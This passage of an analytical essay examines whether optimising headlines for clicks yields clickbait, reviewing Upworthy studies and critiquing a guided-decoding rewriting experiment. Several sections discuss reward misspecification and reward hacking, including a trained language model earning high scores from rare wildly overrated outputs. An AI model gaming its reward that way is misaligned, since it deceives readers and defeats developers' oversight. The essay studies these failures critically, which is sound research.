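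Penalties, hard limits, instructions and filters all target unwanted wording. Readers' refusal and a limit on movement can work without anyone identifying clickbait, so they are negative constraints only in a loose sense. Either one alone could still make the fourth premise false.

Aperstein and colleagues use a weighted penalty, which a large enough gain in clicks can outweigh, so it does not guarantee safety. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the omitted-attributes model to scores that count everything people value but make the wrong trade-offs. Any outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse can result from optimising some score of this kind. That includes whichever of these outcomes people like least.

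The paper's example is a restaurant system trained on a score that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the score sets the wrong trade-off between them, the system sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The result shows that such scores exist, but it doesn't show that developers are likely to choose one. Still, adding accuracy to a headline score is not enough, because somebody has to decide how many clicks a given amount of accuracy is worth.

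A penalty can also be too narrow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) constructs mathematical cases in which suppressing one bias in a score redirects the optimisation towards another. A headline system penalised only for exaggeration might instead favour headlines that imply a secret, which can attract readers without exaggerating.

Limits on movement are common in training language models on human preferences. Developers usually measure movement by the KL divergence, which is larger the more the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Training then aims to maximise

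expected score − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can give good results if the errors in the score are unrelated to true quality and extreme errors are sufficiently rare. If extreme errors are common enough, a model can earn an enormous average score while barely moving and without getting any better. It only has to produce a wildly overrated text once in a while.

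Two scoring models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to meet the condition on extreme values, and a click rate meets it because it cannot exceed 100%. But clickbait breaks the other condition, because the same wording inflates the score and misleads the reader.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more direct guarantee by deriving a minimum for the gain in true quality. This minimum is the measured gain minus a penalty for how far the system has moved from its starting point. Sometimes no change to the system can raise the minimum above zero, and then the guarantee only protects against quality getting worse. Both approaches compare a system with its starting point, so neither would help much if the model already wrote clickbait.

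Readers' refusal to consume poor content also has limits. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model platforms where creators compete for recommendations. Quality makes an item more worthwhile to the reader, and gaming tricks such as clickbait make it less so. Readers consume an item only if it is at least as good as their alternatives. This rules out content that is all tricks, but a good article can carry a fair amount of manipulation and still be worth reading. The model also assumes that readers can judge an item before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues admit this is a simplification, and it is a large one for clickbait because readers often discover the trick only after clicking.

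### Whether any real system is unconstrained

With so many possible constraints, a working system with none at all is hard to find. Upworthy's editors had the final say over its headlines, and commercial language models arrive with safety training. Even with its clickbait penalty set to zero, the system built by Aperstein and colleagues remains tied to the ordinary probabilities of its base model. It scores each candidate token as

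log(base model's probability) + 0.5 × engagement score

If the engagement score for a single attribute runs from 0 to 1, the second term can multiply the probability of one token relative to another by at most about 1.65. A word that is very improbable under the base model therefore stays improbable. How much protection this gives depends on the base model's probabilities, which come partly from the headlines in its training text.

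The claim about absent constraints is easier to defend as a comparison, in which a system produces more clickbait as its constraints weaken. In the invented example, reducing the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1 to 0 raises s from 5 to 8 to 10. Researchers can test the comparison without finding a system that has no constraints.

### Whether a long-run measure would be enough

A publisher might argue that a score could count only attention without favouring manipulation, if it counted the right kind of attention. On this view, readers who feel cheated stop coming back, so a system that maximised visits over a year would learn to avoid clickbait by itself.

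YouTube's experience partly supports the objection. In 2012 the company switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the company reported that clicks fell in the short term but more users kept coming back in the long term. This fits the idea that some clicks had been bad for business. The result does not show whether titles became more honest, because a recommender can increase watch time by choosing different videos.

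In the invented example, suppose each unit of harm reduces the publisher's later clicks by k percentage points. Maximising long-run clicks is then the same as applying a penalty with weight k. If k is 1, the system needs no other constraint, but if k is 0.1, it still goes as far as s = 8. A long-run measure does penalise clickbait, but how much depends on how readers react, and it covers only harm that affects whether they return.

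Some harm does not keep readers away. A reader who believes the headline about Aldmere's councillors meeting behind closed doors, and never learns that the session was routine, has no reason to stop visiting. Neither do people who absorb a false impression from a headline without opening the article. Other harm falls partly on competitors. When someone tired of misleading headlines gives up on online news altogether, the site responsible loses only its own share of that person's visits.

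Long-run attention can also grow for bad reasons. Immorlica and colleagues point out that creators can increase watch time by making better videos or by exploiting viewers' difficulty resisting temptation. Someone who keeps watching out of habit still counts as a success, even if they would rather have stopped.

Long-run effects are also hard to trace to particular headlines. A click comes within seconds of the headline that caused it, while a reader who leaves after a year may have seen thousands. Publishers therefore have a practical reason to keep clicks in the score alongside slower measures, as YouTube did. But clicks are valuable mainly as a means to other goals, such as informed or loyal readers, so rewarding them directly can be risky.

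*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows the risk in a deliberately extreme example. An agent gets a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can do so again. A reward one-twentieth as large, given for as long as the agent stays at an intermediate point on the way to the goal, is enough to keep it there. A score that combined loyalty with a little credit for each click could fail in the same way, because clicks come quickly and loyalty takes months to build.

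## Whether manipulative headlines win more clicks

The argument's second premise is that for any given article, some manipulative headline gets more clicks than every honest one. Hardly anyone has tested this directly. Researchers have usually tested whether a device common in clickbait, such as an emotional word or a question, attracts more readers on average, and their findings seem to conflict.

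### Emotional words in the Upworthy tests

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used about 105,000 headlines from 22,743 Upworthy tests to study whether negative words attract clicks. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they received the data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. After dropping tests with only one headline and merging duplicates, they analysed 53,699 headlines in 12,448 tests, with 2.8 million clicks from 205 million views.

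A standard dictionary supplied the lists of positive words ("love", "beautiful") and negative words ("wrong", "awful"). In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word takes the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views.

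The effect is small but probably real. According to *A new take on an old adage*, a news item from LMU Munich, two teams submitted papers on this question in the same week. They had used the same data and got almost identical results, so they merged their work. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one team's choices, but the data came only from one publisher's readers.

It is less clear that the finding concerns manipulation. Counting negative words with a dictionary doesn't show whether "awful" exaggerates a minor problem or describes a massacre, and Robertson and colleagues did not compare the headlines with the articles. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so the headlines in a test could differ in other ways. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%, while "12 Minutes.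 If You Support Our Troops, Sacrifice at Least That Much To Them" had a rate of 0.21%. The first has more negative words, but it also reveals what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but not for how much of the story a headline reveals.

The results for particular emotions fit the premise even less well. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. One standard deviation more sadness or fear changed the odds of a click by only 0.7%. In an exploratory analysis, blends of emotions such as outrage were associated with more clicks. A system trained on these clicks might learn to write sadder headlines, but not more frightening ones.

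Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, examined a wider range of cues in the same archive, including grammar and motivation as well as emotion. They had people check that their text measures captured the intended qualities, then tested how each quality affected clicks. Wording affected clicks, but not always in the direction that earlier research and industry advice predicted, so an editor who followed the usual tips could lose readers.

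Some devices that win clicks are honest. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) reports research by Todd Rogers, Hillary Shulman and David Markowitz which found that headlines made of short, common words drew more readers at both the *Washington Post* and Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues also found a small advantage for simpler headlines, but it was not statistically significant in a model that let the effects of emotional words vary from test to test. A system that optimises for clicks might gain readers just by making its headlines clearer.

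### How much a headline can withhold

Withholding information, perhaps the best-known clickbait tactic, doesn't reliably win clicks either. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found a curved relation between how concrete a headline is and how often readers select it, so making a headline vaguer can reduce its appeal.

Research by Kormelink and Meijer, which Molina and colleagues cite, suggests that people sometimes skip an article that interests them because the headline has already told them everything. They also skip articles when the headline tells them too little to make them want more. People seem to need some idea of what they are missing to become curious.

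Vague headlines won some individual Upworthy tests and lost others. The vague appeal to support the troops lost badly to a headline that described the story. But in a test about a child and some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", which reveals almost nothing, won at 1.10%, beating "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" at 0.83%. Single tests are weak evidence about vagueness in general, but they show why an average over thousands of headlines can hide large effects in both directions.

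A curved relation means that a system optimising for clicks would stop short of the vaguest possible headline, but it might still go too far for an honest publisher. Clicks in the invented example also levelled off, but only after the headline had gone well beyond what the article supported.

### Experiments in which clickbait had no advantage

Molina and colleagues tested whether clickbait affected people who knew they were in a study. They defined clickbait by seven wording features: questions, lists, words such as "what" and "why", pointing words such as "this", positive superlatives, negative superlatives, and verbs such as "should".

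In the first experiment, 149 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw eight headlines. Seven had one clickbait feature each and the eighth had none. Participants could press "read more", "share", both or neither. They pressed "read more" on 56% of the headlines without a clickbait feature, compared with 52% of lists, 40% of questions and 37% of headlines with verbs such as "should". The headlines without a clickbait feature also aroused the most curiosity, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale, while the seven kinds of clickbait averaged between 3.51 and 4.12.

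The headlines were about different stories, however, so the topics may explain the gap. People may have cared more about a law on police killings than about Taylor Swift's crop tops. Also, "non-clickbait" meant only that a headline lacked the seven features, so that group could still include sensational headlines. One, about the Associated Press revealing a "Secret Deal" with Iran, ended with an exclamation mark.

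In the second experiment, Molina and colleagues removed the difference in topic by randomly assigning 249 people to one of eight headlines for a single article about Iran's nuclear programme. Clicking, sharing and curiosity did not differ significantly between the headlines. But with only about 31 people per headline, a simple comparison of two headlines would have reached significance only if the share choosing to read more differed by roughly 25 percentage points. A gain the size of the one Robertson and colleagues found would have been too small to detect.

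The experiment also cannot show whether implying a secret attracts readers, because all eight headlines contain the word "secret", including the supposedly plain one, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program".

These experiments are evidence against a crude version of the premise, that adding a question or a superlative reliably makes people want to read. They provide little evidence about exaggeration, implied secrecy or emotional distortion, because Molina and colleagues varied the headlines' form and did not measure how accurately each one represented its article.

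### Clicks, shares and stated interest

Clickbait did better in the third study by Molina and colleagues, which measured the public's response to 371 published headlines. They added up Facebook shares, comments and reactions, and Pinterest pins, and classified the headlines with four clickbait detectors, which often disagreed. In the results for three of the detectors, headlines with lists, pointing words or words such as "what" got more engagement than those classified as non-clickbait. But the study didn't assign headlines at random, and popular topics may simply attract that kind of wording.

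Park, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *How-to Present News on Social Media*, tried to control for topic by matching similar articles. They collected news articles that eight outlets had shared on Twitter in 2018, along with the outlets' tweets about them. A classifier labelled each headline and tweet as clickbait or not. For each outlet, they then compared tweets that turned a plain headline into clickbait with tweets about similar articles that reworded a plain headline but kept it plain. They obtained usable estimates for five outlets.

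| Outlet | Change in retweets | Change in likes | Change in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +32 | +70 | +7 |
| *The Economist* | +7 | +8 | No reliable estimate |
| Fox News | +15 | +88 | −31 |
| HuffPost | +5 | +27 | +2 |
| ClickHole | −17 | −94 | No reliable estimate |

Tweets with clickbait wording got more retweets and likes at four outlets and fewer at ClickHole, a site that parodies clickbait. The sizes of these differences are hard to compare because the *New York Times* had 43.7 million followers and ClickHole had fewer than half a million. At Fox News, clickbait tweets got more likes but fewer replies, so whether clickbait appears to increase engagement can depend on which response a researcher counts.

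*The Economist* oddly gained retweets from changes in both directions, about seven when it turned plain headlines into clickbait tweets and about nine when it turned clickbait headlines into plain ones. Its staff may have been good at choosing which headlines to change, or the matching may have missed something, since matching on an article's text cannot account for an editor's sense that a particular story needs a livelier tweet.

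Park and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kuiken and colleagues that looked at clicks more directly. Editors at Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, had rewritten the headlines of 1,828 articles. Kuiken and colleagues compared each original headline with its rewrite and found that rewriting a headline as clickbait was likely to increase views.

People may click and share for different reasons, because a click is private while a share tells other people something about the person who shares. Robertson and colleagues suggest this as a reason why fear and anger, which earlier studies had linked to sharing, did not increase clicks at Upworthy. Clicks can also differ from comments. One study cited by Park and colleagues found that 40% to 59% of the most-clicked items were not among the most-commented on the same site. A system rewarded for shares might therefore favour manipulative headlines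 when one rewarded for clicks would not, or the reverse.

Saying you would read a story is different from clicking on it. Participants in a study may avoid headlines that make them look gullible, and they don't see those headlines in an everyday setting. Molina and colleagues note that plain headlines tended to do better in earlier experiments, while clickbait tended to do better in studies that applied automatic detectors to public data. The experiments control better for topic, but the public data are closer to ordinary behaviour.

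### What happens when editors remove the manipulation

Another way to test the premise is to make a manipulative headline honest and see how many readers it loses. Rony did this with nine misleading headlines, mostly about health, science and lifestyle, in *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (2025), a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation. Rony corrected three by removing emotional language, three by restoring missing context and three by adding a sign of uncertainty.

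One of the emotional headlines was "Bloody secret revealed: Blood of unborn cows used to create lab-grown meat". The corrected version dropped the first three words, which removed the implied secret and some of the shock. Each of the 399 participants saw three headlines of one type, either all misleading or all corrected. They rated how credible the headlines were and how likely they themselves were to read, share or ignore them.

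Removing the emotional language raised credibility from −1.17 to 0.28 on an index with a standard deviation of about 1. Engagement barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10 on a similar index. People also understood the stories better, answering an average of 1.8 of three questions correctly instead of 0.8. Restoring context and adding uncertainty improved understanding too, again without a detectable loss of engagement.

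These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that honest headlines are as appealing as manipulative ones. About 65 people saw each version of the emotional headlines, and the data are compatible with a loss or gain of around a third of a standard deviation. Rony designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, but publishers care about much smaller ones. The corrected headlines may also have kept most of their appeal because the facts were striking, such as the detail about blood from unborn cows, which is arresting even without the words "Bloody secret revealed".

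Participants also chose which of four headlines they would be most likely to click. Rony reworded the competing headlines to match the one being tested, so an emotional headline competed with other emotional headlines. The test therefore couldn't show whether a manipulative headline would gain clicks by standing out on a page of sober ones. Rony reports a hint (p = 0.056) that removing emotion made people more likely to choose a headline, but this result compares those headlines with different ones corrected by adding context, not with their own misleading versions.

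A model can also win over a particular audience without making headlines more negative. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics’ Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) had the language model Llama 3 rewrite headlines of climate articles. The model had to stay true to the article while avoiding wording that contradicted the views of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening.

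About 2,000 Americans then saw either the original or the rewritten headlines in a simulated social media feed, mixed with other science news. Among the 469 sceptics, rewriting raised the share of climate headlines they upvoted by 11 percentage points. It raised the share they bookmarked by 7 points, but a difference that size could easily be chance in a group this small (p = 0.157). People who accepted that humans are causing climate change responded about equally to both versions.

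The original headlines were ordinary journalism, so the study did not measure how much interest headlines lose when manipulation is removed. It shows that wording suited to an audience can attract more interest without added negativity or sensationalism, at least when people check the output. Of the initial 58 headlines, 11 dropped out because they failed to improve sceptics' expectations. Llama 3 had judged all its selected headlines not misleading, but a professional fact-checker applying a strict standard rejected 19 of the remaining 47, which left 28.

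Even the approved headlines raise a question about honesty. In one of the paper's examples, "Aircraft Turbulence is Worsening with Climate Change. Studying Birds Could Help" became "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies". The new headline is true and less alarming, but it omits climate change, which a sceptic might want to avoid. In some analyses, sceptics who read an article after choosing its rewritten headline were more likely to regret the choice. Bago and colleagues suggest that the rewritten headlines led these readers to more negative or alarming articles than they would otherwise have picked. Trust in the articles did not measurably fall.

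### Readers tire of a device

A headline style that attracts readers when it is new may stop working when every site uses it. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks, and they suggest that its style worked best while it was novel. The odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation of time, far more than any effect of emotional words.

That decline does not come from a randomised comparison, because all the headlines in a given test ran at the same time. Upworthy's audience, page layout and choice of stories may all have changed over those two years. Still, the explanation fits what some readers say. A young woman Rony interviewed said that after a misleading headline she would probably avoid others with similar wording, though she thought she might eventually forget and start following the source again.

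Reader fatigue with familiar headline formulas could help explain why studies from different years disagree, and why a headline in Upworthy's style might do badly today. Fatigue gives less protection against a system that keeps testing headlines, because when readers stop responding to one formula, its click rate falls and the system tries something else, which could be a plainer headline or a newer trick.

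### The average headline and the best one

All these studies estimate how a type of headline performs on average, but a system optimising for clicks publishes the best headline it can find, which can come from a type that does not have the highest average. Suppose a system writes 25 honest drafts and 25 manipulative drafts for each article, and that both kinds have an average click rate of 1.40%. The manipulative drafts' click rates vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points compared with 0.30 for the honest drafts, because some manipulative headlines intrigue readers and others annoy them.

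If the rates follow a normal distribution, the best honest draft will have a click rate of about 1.99% and the best manipulative draft about 2.28%. The draft with the highest click rate will be manipulative for about six articles in seven, even though a study comparing average click rates would correctly find no difference between honest and manipulative drafts.

A small average advantage in clicks has much less influence than a difference in spread. If manipulative drafts averaged 2.3% more clicks, borrowing the figure for one negative word, and both kinds had a standard deviation of 0.30, the winner would be manipulative only about 56% of the time. The result therefore depends most on how much click rates vary within each kind of headline, which none of these studies measured. The number of drafts of each kind matters too, since a system that wrote mostly honest ones would find better honest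 headlines.

Click rates varied a lot between Upworthy headlines for the same story, which gives optimisation plenty to exploit. The winning cartoon headline had a click rate 29% higher than its nearest rival's, and an extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% on average. Some of that variation is luck, and some comes from honest improvements such as naming the subject. But it would be surprising if the most attractive headline were a fair one for every article.

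The evidence does not support the claim that clickbait generally wins more clicks, or that readers respond more strongly the further a headline departs from the facts. But for some articles and audiences, a thorough search will probably find a manipulative headline that gets more clicks than the honest ones it finds. To confirm this and learn how often it happens, researchers would need to generate many headlines for each article, compare them with the text to judge which are manipulative, and test the best of each kind on real readers.

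## The headline rewriting experiment without a clickbait penalty

Aperstein and colleagues ran the same rewriting system with its clickbait penalty switched off and then on. How much we can learn from this comparison about optimising for attention depends on what counts as engaging in the system.

### The training headlines

The neutral headlines were Reuters headlines from the ISOT Fake News Dataset, a collection for training fake-news detectors. Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news* lists 21,416 of the dataset's articles as "real", all from Reuters. Aperstein and colleagues assumed that these headlines contained no clickbait and scored each one zero on all ten attributes in their rubric.

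GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote one clickbait version of each headline. In each prompt, the researchers named up to three tactics, such as exaggeration or a curiosity gap, and instructed the model to keep the underlying facts. They labelled each rewrite as clickbait and recorded the tactics named in its prompt.

These labels show which tactic the researchers requested, which is not always the one the model used. The paper prints four examples, and none fits its tactic well. Prompted for a curiosity gap in the White House budget story, the model withheld almost nothing and added "shocking", which is exaggeration. Prompted for exaggeration, it wrote "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law", which creates a curiosity gap and leaves out the lawsuit that the story was about. Prompted for alarm about Switzerland's broadcasting fee, it implied a secret. Prompted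 for a list or superlative, it wrote "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither. A classifier trained on such labels might learn to associate "shocking" with a curiosity gap.

Labelling by instruction can also mark a fairly honest headline as clickbait. Nofar and colleagues used the same approach for their earlier dataset, and one of their curiosity-gap examples is "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" It names the company, the cause and the effect, so it withholds very little. When asked to find the clickbait it had written, without being given any examples, GPT-4o identified only 55%. Either GPT-4o was poor at detecting clickbait, or many of its headlines were not obviously clickbait.

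### Two classifiers for unfinished headlines

Aperstein and colleagues used these headlines to fine-tune two copies of BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt to classify text. One copy, the clickbait scorer, estimates the probability that a headline is clickbait. The other, the engagement model, estimates how strongly a headline uses each of the ten tactics.

To prepare both classifiers for unfinished headlines, the researchers took every possible beginning of each training headline and gave it the whole headline's label. "The White House budget chief" appears twice in the data, once labelled neutral and once labelled clickbait. The two headlines first differ at the next word, which is "expects" in the Reuters headline and "reveals" in the clickbait version. Very short beginnings carry little information, so the researchers gave them less weight in training. A full stop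 marked complete headlines.

The clickbait scorer achieved an AUROC above 0.99 on headlines held back from training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen clickbait headline scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Aperstein and colleagues say they expected a near-perfect result because the same controlled process produced both the training and test headlines. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the scorer would recognise clickbait that publishers write.

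The figure is also doubtful because Reuters supplied all the neutral headlines and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait, so a classifier could do well just by recognising phrases the model often uses. A scorer that had learned this shortcut might penalise a plain, accurate headline because it sounded like a language model's writing.

The engagement model's task was harder. It was most reliable on curiosity gaps and on lists and superlatives, and least reliable on sensationalism and ambiguous references. It also confused emotional triggers with sensational wording, two tactics that overlap a lot.

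The researchers did not train either classifier on the kind of headline the system is meant to produce. They did not generate any headlines to illustrate the honest uses in their rubric, and their training data contain only Reuters headlines and clickbait.

### One step of the decoding rule

At each step, the system gives every candidate for the next token a score:

log(base model's probability) + λpos × engagement signal − λneg × clickbait score

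The weight λpos controls how strongly the system favours engaging wording, and λneg controls how strongly it penalises clickbait. Setting λneg to 0 turns the penalty off. The engagement signal is the sum of the engagement model's scores for the chosen tactics. A user can also subtract a tactic's score to discourage it, or ignore the tactic.

Suppose the headline so far reads "The White House budget chief reveals" and the next word will be either "notable" or "shocking". All the numbers here are invented. The base model assigns "shocking" half the probability of "notable". The engagement signal is 0.9 for "shocking" and 0.3 for "notable", and their clickbait scores are 0.95 and 0.2.

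With λpos at 0.5, the difference in engagement adds 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3 to the score of "shocking" relative to "notable". Because the scores are logarithms, adding 0.3 multiplies the ratio of the two words' probabilities by e^0.3, or about 1.35. With λneg at 1, the difference in clickbait scores then subtracts 0.75, which multiplies the ratio by e^−0.75, or about 0.47.

| Stage | "Shocking" relative to "notable" | Probability of "shocking" |
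|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.500 | 33% |
| With the engagement signal | 0.675 | 40% |
| With the engagement signal and the penalty | 0.319 | 24% |

The penalty makes "shocking" less likely than it was under the base model, but the word would still appear about one time in four.

The original FUDGE method would be much stricter. Yang and Klein add the logarithm of the classifier's probability, while Aperstein and colleagues subtract the probability itself. In this example, the probabilities of avoiding clickbait are 0.05 for "shocking" and 0.8 for "notable". FUDGE would make "shocking" 16 times less likely relative to "notable", leaving it with a probability of about 4%. The headline study's rule would need a λneg of about 3.7 to have the same effect. With λneg at 1, the penalty can reduce one word's odds against another by a factor of at most about 2.7, however certain the scorer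 is, so a stronger penalty might stop clickbait that gets past this one.

The penalty's effect also depends on where in the headline it is applied. Once a headline begins "You won't believe", every possible next word will probably get a high clickbait score. Subtracting nearly the same amount from every candidate barely changes their relative odds, so the penalty does little to make the headline less clickbaity. It has the most effect where some next words would lead to clickbait and others wouldn't.

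### The five published rewrites

Aperstein and colleagues print five headlines that the system rewrote with λpos at 0.5, first with λneg at 0 and then with λneg at 1. They describe the penalised versions as more restrained and informative. A comparison with the original headlines, and with the articles behind three of them, only partly supports that description.

The penalty arguably helped with a story about gambling in Venezuela, where the target was exaggeration. Without it, the system wrote "Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets". The Reuters article, *Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling*, describes people gambling in desperation and a lottery that had become a craze, so the strong wording has some basis. "High-Stakes" is more doubtful, since the cheapest ticket cost a quarter of a US cent at the black-market rate. But the stakes were not trivial for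 an unemployed nurse in the article, who often spent 5,000 to 10,000 bolivars a day, at least 2% of the monthly minimum wage.

With the penalty, the headline became "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck". It drops the high stakes but keeps the desperation and frenzy, and it no longer mentions gambling.

The second story was headlined "Arctic drilling hits speed bumps in U.S. tax bill", and the system had to make an unexpected association. Both rewrites begin "Frozen ambitions stall", and neither mentions drilling or the Arctic. The unpenalised version continues with the "unexpectedly icy waters of fiscal legislation", and the penalised version with "Washington's fiscal freeze". The penalised version is shorter and less florid, but readers could take it to mean a freeze on public spending, which the original headline doesn't mention.

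In the football example, the original headline reported that Harry Kane had broken a personal record and that Dortmund had lost. The unpenalised rewrite asks what is behind Kane's "remarkable milestone" and says that Dortmund's defeat "adds to the drama". The penalised rewrite, "Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?", omits both facts and makes larger claims about Kane.

The Apple example goes further wrong, because the headline written with the penalty is more like clickbait than the one written without it. The unpenalised version, "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy", is fairly sober. With the penalty, the system wrote "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets". The source article, a Reuters report published by Fortune as *Apple Case Exposes Ongoing Government Rift Over Encryption Policy*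 (2016), supports the opening phrase, since it cites four people who said that some officials were more open about their concerns behind closed doors. But it reveals no encryption secrets, and instead describes a policy dispute over whether technology companies should have to give investigators access to encrypted data. The word "Secrets", which appears only in the penalised version, therefore implies something that the article does not deliver.

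The Lockheed Martin example has a similar problem. In the original headline, the company had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system wrote "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" This is vague, and "investment" is an odd word for a purchase. With the penalty, it wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This version drops the contract's value and adds a suggestion that the public is paying too much.

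The contract appears to be one that the Pentagon announced in December 2016. EghtesadOnline's *Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract* (2016) has almost the same headline and says the contract was for F-35A aircraft for South Korea. Hoffman (2016) reports that the US Navy committed Foreign Military Sales funds to it. Under the Foreign Military Sales programme, the Pentagon can arrange contracts between foreign governments and American arms manufacturers, according to Business Standard's *US gives Lockheed Martin contract for F-35 fighters*. Nothing in these reports suggests that the contract burdened American taxpayers, though most readers would take the question to be about such a burden.

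In three of the five pairs, the penalised headline makes a bolder or darker suggestion than the unpenalised one. Other readers might judge the football pair differently, but it is hard to dispute that the penalised Apple and Lockheed headlines have the faults the penalty is supposed to reduce.

Aperstein and colleagues do not explain how they chose the five headlines or how many rewrites the system produced for each. If the system picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, two runs with identical settings will often produce different headlines, so one pair isn't enough to separate the effect of the penalty from luck. Even if the five headlines were a random sample and the penalty had improved all of them, the result would be compatible with a penalty that helps only about 55% of the time. The researchers report "measurable gains in engagement salience" with the penalty on,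 but give no measurements. Nobody rated the rewritten headlines or had the chance to click on them.

### What the engagement signal rewards

The main problem is how the experiment measures engagement in the setting without a penalty, and a larger sample would not fix it. This setting is supposed to represent a system that seeks only attention. Its engagement model learned to recognise tactics in headlines that GPT-4o-mini had written on instructions to exaggerate, alarm or withhold information. It did not learn from clicks, shares or any other response from readers. The more a headline resembles this labelled clickbait, the higher its engagement signal.

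The unpenalised system was therefore steered towards clickbait from the start. Any clickbait it produces shows that the steering works, but not that seeking attention leads to clickbait. Seeking attention and writing clickbait are different goals, since fearful words lowered click rates at Upworthy and vague headlines sometimes lost badly. Aperstein and colleagues do not print the instructions given to the base model for the rewriting. If those instructions named the target tactic, the model had a second reason to write clickbait.

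The overlap between the two classifiers creates a further difficulty. In the training data, a headline counts as clickbait exactly when its prompt named at least one tactic. Suppose both classifiers learned their labels perfectly, so that every score is 0 or 1. A headline that uses one target tactic then gets the following total from the two signals:

- without the penalty, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- with the penalty, 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −0.5

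A neutral headline gets 0 in both cases. The penalised system would therefore discourage the tactic it was supposed to use, and any liveliness in its headlines would come from the base model rather than the engagement signal.

With two target tactics, the engagement signal can reach 2. The penalised total is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the system does not favour a neutral headline over one that uses both tactics. Only the Apple and Lockheed rewrites had two target tactics, which may be why the penalty helped so little in those cases, although real scores for unfinished headlines won't be exactly 0 or 1.

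The guidance favours an engaging headline over a neutral one only if the engaging headline scores high for the tactic and low for clickbait. No training headline had that combination of labels. The system can find such a headline only where its two classifiers disagree, either because the headline really is lively and honest or because one classifier is wrong, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

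Yang and Klein also combine several classifiers, but they add the signals together on the assumption that the properties are conditionally independent. This means that, given the text so far, knowing whether the finished text will have one property doesn't help predict whether it will have the other. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for the metre and rhyme of a line of verse, but it cannot hold for clickbait and clickbait tactics, because in this dataset the presence of a tactic is what makes a headline clickbait.

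### The best case for the study

Aperstein and colleagues have a good reply to some of this. If clickbait and honest engagement differ only in degree, as they assume, the system can be trained on extreme examples and the lack of moderate ones matters little, much as a thermometer marked at freezing and boiling can measure the temperatures in between. The engagement model only has to learn which changes make a headline livelier, and the two weights determine how far the system takes those changes.

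Guided decoding has worked well elsewhere. Yang and Klein used it to keep text on a topic such as science or politics, and asked three people to assess each of 420 pairs of outputs. The raters judged 78% of the guided texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of those from the same model without guidance. They also rated the guided texts slightly more fluent, at 4.30 out of 5 compared with 4.11. So the headline study's weaknesses are not a reason to reject guided decoding in general.

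Comparing the clickbait scorer to a thermometer works only if its scores rise steadily as headlines become more manipulative. The scorer was trained on labels of 0 and 1, and separating those extremes almost perfectly doesn't show that it can rank the headlines between them. The comparison also fails for faults that are not matters of degree. For example, the question about taxpayers misleads by what it implies about who is paying, though none of its words is especially strong.

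The paper still supports a more modest claim by showing how developers can add an adjustable clickbait penalty to an existing language model. The researchers have published their code and data, so others could run thousands of rewrites and count the results.

To extend their method, Aperstein and colleagues propose using large-scale tests on readers to set the two weights to the standards of a particular publisher or platform. They also suggest separate penalties for individual tactics, such as false urgency or emotional manipulation. A penalty for implied secrecy might have helped with the Apple headline. They would also use the method in systems that revise text over several rounds or learn by reinforcement, and try it on summaries and social media posts.

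### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test would start with an engagement signal that is based on what readers do and predicts which of two headlines for the same article will get more clicks. The signal could come from the Upworthy headline tests that Ye and colleagues used, once researchers remove any with faulty randomisation.

The clickbait scorer also needs different training, on headlines that people have checked against the articles, including many that are both lively and fair. Both the clickbait and the fair headlines should include some written by people and some by language models, so that the scorer can't rely on authorship to tell them apart. It should receive the article as well as the headline.

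The researchers would then give the base model several hundred articles from different publishers, with the same instruction each time: write an accurate headline that people will want to read. The instruction would not mention any tactic. For each article, the system would write many headlines under each of these conditions:

- the base model with no guidance
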